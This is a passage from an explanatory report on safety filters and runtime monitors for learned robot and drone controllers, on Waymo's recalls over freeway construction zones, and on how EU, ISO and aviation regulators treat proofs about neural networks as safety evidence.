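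If a shield keeps a robot from falling down the stairs during training, the robot's network may never learn to avoid them. Removing the shield after training would then be dangerous. Engineers can keep the shield in place, or penalize the network during training each time the shield intervenes.

### Supervising motions learned from demonstration

People can teach a robot arm a movement by guiding it through a few examples, but the learned motion may run into an obstacle that wasn't there during the demonstrations. *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026) adds a supervisor that doesn't depend on how the arm learned.

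Before the arm moves, the software divides the possible positions and velocities of its hand into cells. Starting from the goal, it collects every cell from which some acceleration is certain to lead towards the goal without touching an obstacle, despite bounded disturbances. During the movement, the supervisor predicts which cells the learned command could lead to next. If they are all in the collection, the arm carries out the command. Otherwise, the supervisor looks up the safe accelerations for the current cell and picks one that stays close to the learned path.

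Kumar and colleagues compared this with a filter based on barrier and Lyapunov functions, in 300 simulated movements that traced handwriting:

| | Supervisor | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal within the rules | 95.7% | 65.7% |
| Collided | 0% | 18% |
| Exceeded acceleration limits | 0% | 43.3% |

Only 217 of the 300 movements had obstacles. If these count as independent trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of about 1.4% on the collision rate with the supervisor. The supervisor's 13 failures were mostly timeouts and joints reaching their limits. The cells describe only the hand, so the proof doesn't cover the joints or rule out an elbow hitting a shelf.

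The timeouts may point to a gap in the method. The supervisor checks that the goal is still reachable after each command, but it doesn't require the hand to move closer to the goal. A learned motion that repeated the same loop could pass every check without ever reaching the goal.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a real Franka arm while someone pushed it. It stopped 8.8 to 9.6 millimetres from the goal, within the 10-millimetre tolerance. The obstacle was virtual, so the test didn't show whether the robot could detect a real one. With moving obstacles, the software has to recompute the cells during the movement. If it finds no safe plan, the robot may carry out the learned command without any guarantee.

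### A filter that adapts to the wind

The pillar calculation assumed that the robot moves exactly as commanded. Suppose a draught can add up to 0.2 metres per second along each axis. In the worst case, this makes h fall faster by 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8 per second, so the filter has to correct the command further, to (0.31, 0.23). If measurements later show that the draught never exceeds 0.05 metres per second, (0.49, 0.17) is enough, so a good estimate of the disturbance lets the robot drive faster without giving up safety.

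Pan and colleagues' Neural Barriers filter makes this adjustment in flight. A network learns the difference between the drone's real motion and the motion its model predicts, and retrains about twice a second. Conformal prediction bounds the network's recent errors ten times a second. The filter corrects the drone's command 100 times a second to account for the worst disturbance within that bound.

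Pan and colleagues flew a 38-gram quadrotor in a figure of eight around two obstacles, with fans blowing at 7.6 metres per second. The drone had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle. These are averages over five flights for each version:

| Filter | Time spent too close | Average distance from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case filter without a learned model | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
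| Two versions of an older adaptive filter | 53% | 0.06 m |
| Four versions of Neural Barriers | 0.38–1.43% | 0.12–0.18 m |

Neural Barriers was far safer than the older adaptive filter, but it crossed the boundary more often than the worst-case filter. The version that began to adapt after only about four seconds of data came roughly 12 centimetres too close at its worst. These crossings are consistent with the guarantee. Its bound on the disturbance has a confidence level of 90%, so the disturbance may exceed the bound a tenth of the time, or an average of ten times a second at 100 corrections a second.

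The paper gives payloads as another reason for adapting, but its experiments cover only wind and simulated forces. A drone's weight changes as soon as it picks up a parcel, but the network needs time to learn the change.

### Filters around large robot policies

Filters are attractive for vision-language-action models because no other method in this field can give such large networks a closed-loop guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. The large model generates actions, and the monitor either blocks them or passes them to the motors.

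This paper is a research agenda, and hardware tests are still small. The clearest test is the wheeled Stretch robot's 18 runs with a shield. Pan and colleagues also mention SHIELD, a 2025 filter for humanoid robots that learns the random part of their motion from recordings.

These filters enforce rules about distance, which a LiDAR can measure. A household robot must also avoid pouring boiling water into a plastic bag, and nobody has a barrier function for that. So for a large policy, a filter can guarantee that the arm won't hit the cupboard, but the choice of what to pick up and where to put it remains unverified.

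### When the filter can't help

**The state estimate is wrong.** Suppose the distance sensor on the robot approaching the wall reads 0.2 metres too far. At a true distance of 2.4 metres, the switch receives a reading of 2.6 metres, predicts 2.3 at the next check and allows the command. By then the robot is actually 2.1 metres away, too close to stop in time. The error affects both the learned controller and the switch because they use the same sensor. Engineers can subtract the largest possible error from each reading, if they know it, or give the switch its own sensor.

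Something similar happened to a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. The car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, something briefly hid the officer from view, and the car had a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

**The optimisation has no solution.** For example, a robot is 0.3 metres from a wall, and a forklift 0.4 metres behind it is approaching at 1 metre per second. With α at 1 per second, the barrier for the wall limits the robot to 0.3 metres per second, but the barrier for the forklift requires at least 0.6, so no command satisfies both. Many filters then allow a small violation and penalise it, which keeps the software running but gives up the guarantee. Kumar and colleagues allowed such violations in the barrier filter that had collisions in 18% of their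 trials.

**Some robots can't stop safely.** An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in clear airspace as its safe state. For a spacecraft, they suggest a safe orbit. A walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over, so its backup controller has to find another foothold before stopping.

Even a car can create a new hazard by stopping when it can't continue. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that took a wrong turn onto a freeway in October 2025, although it wasn't qualified for freeways. It stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. About two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. In Miami, a passenger reported that a Waymo braked hard at the edge of its permitted area and blocked a freeway ramp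 for 45 minutes.

**The filter intervenes too often.** Each correction moves the robot away from its learned behavior, sometimes into states that were absent from its training. Its next proposals may then be worse, so the filter has to intervene again. Corrections can also make movements rougher. The supervised arm's acceleration varied about 12 times as much as it did with the barrier filter. A robot that spends most of its time under its backup is safe but gets little done, and its operators will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

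### Noticing that an assumption has failed

A monitor can check some of a proof's assumptions by predicting the robot's next state and comparing it with what happens. The balancing robot should go from a lean of 2 degrees to 1.7 in one step. If it goes to 1.9, something has added 0.2 degrees. The certificate guarantees that the robot will stay within 2 degrees if disturbances add up to 0.3 degrees per step, but that it will settle near upright only if they add no more than about 0.035. The robot still won't fall if the disturbance gets no worse, but it may not settle.

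This check detects an error only once the error noticeably affects the robot's motion. If the robot has a heavier top, with a coefficient of 1.3 instead of 1.1, each step adds an extra fifth of the current lean. Within 0.1 degrees of upright, that is at most 0.02 degrees, so the monitor does not detect it. If a shove tips the robot to 2 degrees, the difference is obvious, but the motor is too weak to bring the robot back from that angle.

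Other assumptions are harder to check because no measurement shows directly whether they hold. For commercial robots, many of these assumptions are part of the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions that the robot is meant for. The geographical part is easy to monitor. A filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) includes a map of Waymo's domain in Northern California, and a car with satellite positioning can detect when it reaches the edge. But the map doesn't show temporary conditions such as a row of traffic cones, so the car can't detect those from its position alone.

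### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's experience on California's freeways in 2026 shows how hard it is for a robot to notice that it has left the conditions it can handle. Waymo doesn't present its cars as formally certified, so this experience doesn't refute any proof.

Waymo first paused its freeway rides in May, after trouble in construction zones. SFist's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026) reports that the company said at the time that its cars safely passed through such zones "more than 10,000 times each day". In June it recalled 3,871 cars. The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes: a car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software to detect when a car was in a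 closed zone and to avoid entering one, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). It gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get round Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

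Waymo told federal regulators about 11 entries into closed lanes since 1 October, none of which caused a collision or an injury. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* adds that three of them happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed its cars' operating conditions to keep them away from closed lanes. These three entries and California's three-car incident may be the same event reported with different dates. If they are separate, the cars left their operating domain even after Waymo narrowed it.

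If the figure of 10,000 zones a day still applied, the 11 entries work out to about one per 36,000 construction zones. The rate for closed freeway lanes must be higher, since most of those zones were probably on ordinary streets. A problem this rare barely affects an overall safety record. Waymo's analysis of 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, but the cars could still be dangerous to road crews on freeways. Sataua also quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who cautions that the software has changed since the cars drove many of those miles.

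A separate monitor would have helped only if it could detect a closed lane when the driving software didn't. With the same cameras and similar training data, it might well make the same mistakes. Live closure data from the road authority would be more independent but would cover only closures that crews report on time. The monitor would also need a safe response. Stopping among construction vehicles or in fast traffic isn't safe, so the car would have to detect the closure early enough to change lanes or leave the freeway.

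In November, Waymo issued a recall over the closed lanes, separate from the one in June, and was still working on the fix. All 4,488 of its driverless vehicles are now under recall (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California will reconsider the ban when Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

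## What do regulators and standards bodies accept as evidence?

California regulators ask Waymo for evidence about cars already on the road, but manufacturers of most other robots need evidence before the first sale. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers most industrial and mobile robots, requires the manufacturer to compile a technical file, assess the machine and sign a declaration before attaching the CE mark. The assessment covers the whole machine, so a proof about its neural network is at most one item in the file.

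### How a machine gets approved

Take a wheeled warehouse robot that drives at up to 3 metres per second under a learned controller.

1. Hazard analysis. The manufacturer lists the ways the robot could hurt someone, such as running into a worker.
2. Required reliability. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades each hazard by how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. A serious injury, frequent exposure and a fair chance of escape give "performance level d". The safety function may then fail dangerously less than once per million hours on average.
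3. Safety function. A laser scanner looks for people in the robot's path, and a safety controller applies the brakes. If the three parts fail dangerously 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 times per million hours, the total is 0.6, which is low enough.
4. Assurance case. The manufacturer sets out an argument, with evidence for each step, that the robot is acceptably safe.
5. Assessment. Manufacturers assess most machines themselves. For the riskiest categories, a notified body, which is an independent organisation accredited for this work, has to examine the machine.

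The failure rates in the third step describe hardware faults, such as a relay that sticks. A network can mistake a crouching worker for a box without any hardware fault, so these rates don't cover that error. To show the same reliability for a learned person detector by testing alone, the manufacturer would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous miss, or 342 years with one robot.

### Where a proof fits

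Suppose the manufacturer has a closed-loop proof that the controller keeps the robot away from people and shelves. The assurance case also needs several claims that the proof can't support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The specification rules out the injuries in the hazard analysis | Expert review, accident records |
| The controller meets the specification under the stated conditions | The proof |
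| The real warehouse and robot satisfy those conditions | Measurements, trials, monitoring |
| The robot runs the network that the engineers verified | Rounding and timing analysis, version control |
| All of this stays true after wear, repairs and retraining | Inspections, new proofs |

A proof about the network alone supports even less. If the network mistakes a worker for a box, a proof of local robustness shows only that the network makes the same mistake on similar images.

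The law and a certificate differ most on the third claim. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to be safe in its intended use and in "conditions which can reasonably be foreseen". A proof covers only the conditions that engineers choose, which may not include every foreseeable one. If the draught from a loading door exceeds the wind limit in the balancing robot's certificate, the robot isn't safe enough to sell, even though the proof is still correct.

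In work for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) used three "overarching properties" to organise the argument for an AI system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. Intent means the written requirements capture what people want, correctness means the system meets them, and innocuity means anything in the system beyond the requirements does no harm. A closed-loop proof is evidence of correctness. Innocuity is hard to show for a neural network because nobody can tell which weights serve which requirement.

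### Industrial robots and European law

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. It covers functions such as emergency stops, speed limits and limits on the space a robot can reach, and it refers to ISO 13849 for their reliability requirements. These functions have to work whatever software plans the robot's motion, so a manufacturer can replace a conventional planner with a learned one and keep much of the safety evidence.

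Standards are voluntary in the EU, but following a "harmonised" one creates a legal presumption that the machine meets the requirements it covers. These are the main dates:

| Rule | Robots it concerns | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Most industrial and mobile robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | For example, robots that identify people remotely by their faces | 2 December 2027 |
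| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | For example, surgical robots | 2 August 2028 |
| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Machines with high-risk AI | By 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance to stay upright | Aimed at 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to the dates in the table. Since 27 July 2026, under the same regulation, those duties no longer apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Until standards for those requirements exist, manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

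Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the change. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and doesn't apply the emergency brake, and which keeps no record of why. The AI Act has binding rules on data and quality management for such systems, but the Machinery Regulation so far has no equivalent. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) is less critical, because the general safety requirements apply in full and the stated aim is to reorganise the duties. But EUROGIP says the result depends on what the Commission writes, and harmonised machinery standards for AI don't exist yet.

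The Machinery Regulation already singles out some learned systems. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* explains that two properties identify the AI products that notified bodies must certify, the use of machine learning to ensure safety functions and "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", and argues that the Regulation's interpretation of it goes far beyond what many technologists would assume. An engineer might take the term to mean only robots that keep learning after sale.

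Authorities can also demand a machine's source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. This may not help much with a learned controller, because the code is a short program that multiplies inputs by weights, and an inspector could not tell from reading it when the robot will turn left.

### Road vehicles, and networks in general

For cars, the older standard ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera fails to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat. The F1/10 car's crashes were of this kind, because its LiDAR behaved normally for a LiDAR near shiny surfaces.

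ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. A closed-loop proof has to start from a scenario described in equations, so it can cover only known scenarios. Manufacturers have to look for unknown ones through road tests, simulation and reports from cars in use.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards' ideas to AI in vehicles. It requires an assurance argument that covers the training data, the trained model and its monitoring after release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must renew, replace or withdraw after three years.

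ISO/IEC 24029 is the standard closest to the methods in this field. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of a neural network, including how stable its output is under small input changes and which outputs it can reach. Part 2 covers only the network, not the closed loop. It doesn't set a pass mark, so a manufacturer still has to justify the size of the input changes it chose.

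### Aviation

Aviation authorities have accepted formal proofs about conventional software under a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Neural networks don't fit that standard well. For critical software, it requires tests that exercise every part of the code, but Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network. For example, the balancing robot's controller runs every line of its code each time it calculates a response, whatever the robot's lean.

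The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "learning assurance", meaning planned steps that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers have to show that the data suits the intended operating conditions, that the model performs well on independent data and copes with disturbances, and that converting it for the aircraft's computer hasn't degraded it. One objective is to quantify a bound on the model's performance on new inputs, which is the kind of result PAC-Bayes theory supplies.

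According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA would at first accept only networks that learn offline from labelled examples, which excluded controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They also report that it would accept no networks at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, where failures could be catastrophic or hazardous. EASA (2026) proposed a third issue of its guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human may not be present. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

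The joint American and European standard, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The planned first edition covers only levels C and D, so it wouldn't support a learned controller whose failure could crash an airliner.

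The FAA prefers to start from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, on how to show compliance for a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is rated level D because the pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. The evidence was the network's design, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and test results.

The FAA also worries that ED-324 emphasises how developers build a network more than how the finished network behaves. That concern should favour formal methods, because a proof is evidence about the finished network. The FAA wants applicants to address properties such as sensitivity (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly), which a network verifier can bound.

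### ForMuLA

The clearest regulator-backed trial of formal methods on a learned component is ForMuLA, which EASA and Collins Aerospace completed in April 2023. The component was a deep network that estimates how much longer an aircraft's mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance.

*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) expresses two main requirements as mathematical properties. Stability means that a small change in the input changes the system's estimate only slightly. Monotonicity constrains how the estimate may respond when a wear signal steadily rises or falls.

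Kirov and colleagues wanted to prove both properties for every possible input, but the tools couldn't do this, so they checked each property in small regions around the points of the test dataset. For each region they combined abstract interpretation, which over-approximates the network's outputs, with a search for counterexamples in simulation. The resulting proofs cover only those regions. They left to future work a bound on how well the local checks approximate the global property.

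EASA's summary concludes that formal methods can help meet several of the agency's objectives, including those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to handle larger models. The report deliberately doesn't recommend any particular tool. The bearing estimator is still a benchmark in the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, the monotonicity checks there cover shifts of 5% to 20% from a given point.

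ForMuLA established that a regulator will consider a proof about a network as evidence. But its network doesn't control anything, so the project did not have to deal with feedback, the plant or sensor delays, and a wrong estimate does less immediate harm than a wrong control command would. A later EASA project, MLEAP, included drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases, which is closer to a robot. Ideally, approval of such a system would include showing that the networks agree with the original lookup table everywhere. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) finds that formal methods have proved selected properties of such networks but that nobody has used them to check for full agreement. Research on *safety nets* aims to address this gap.

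Collins also tried formal methods on a network that does steer. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou. As intended, the aircraft always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An assessor could use both results, and the second is probably more useful to the developers. Cofer expected that simple networks with a few well-defined inputs could qualify even at the highest level, but that complex ones such as vision networks could not.

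### Approving only the safety layer

Many manufacturers avoid these difficulties by seeking approval for a conventional safety layer and leaving the learned controller outside the safety case. On the warehouse robot, this layer consists of the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes. The manufacturers assume that the network could send any command and show that the layer would still prevent a collision.

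Assuming the worst about the network is safer than trusting a test result, and assessors have decades of failure data for scanners and brakes. The approval doesn't depend on the network's size or weights, and neither do the proofs for a Simplex switch. Collins demonstrated a similar design in which a monitor chose between a neural planner and a backup planner, and one scenario used a deliberately defective network.

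Manufacturers also have a legal reason to keep machine learning out of safety functions, because they can then usually avoid the notified body. The Digital Omnibus defines a "safety component" partly by its intended purpose, which the provider determines, and systems intended solely for convenience or performance don't count as having a safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A manufacturer can argue that a bad command from the warehouse robot's network endangers nobody because the brakes will stop the robot, but that argument depends on how reliable the brakes and the scanner are.

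One drawback is that the safety layer slows the robot down. At 3 metres per second, with brakes that deliver 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.5 seconds and 2.25 metres to stop. A worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.4 metres in that time, so the layer has to brake when anyone comes within 4.65 metres. To pass a worker 2 metres away, the robot has to slow to about 1.6 metres per second. A network that could detect that the worker is walking away would allow the robot to go faster, but it would then be performing a safety function and would need its own evidence. Manufacturers of robots for busy warehouses will be tempted to move learning into the safety layer for this reason.

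A safety layer also covers only the hazards it can sense. If the robot stacks boxes badly and the stack falls on someone an hour later, the scanner and brakes would not have been triggered, because the robot never exceeded a speed limit or came near a worker. The hazard analysis must still include the falling stack, and the evidence about that hazard must concern the learned controller or whatever checks its work. Remote supervision can't cover such hazards either. The Machinery Regulation lets a supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, but the control system must still perform the safety functions by itself.

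According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the aviation regulators EASA and the FAA do not lower the required rigour merely because a neural network is a small part of a larger system.

For a wheeled robot that can stop safely, approving the safety layer seems the right way to deal with collisions, and a proof about the network would add little. This does not hold for a two-legged robot, because cutting its power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the layer was meant to protect. Preventing that injury depends on the controller that keeps the robot upright, so the controller belongs in the safety case. ISO 25785-1 has to address this problem. Until it does, a factory can put the robot behind a fence and have it stop when somebody opens the gate, so that it falls where nobody is standing.
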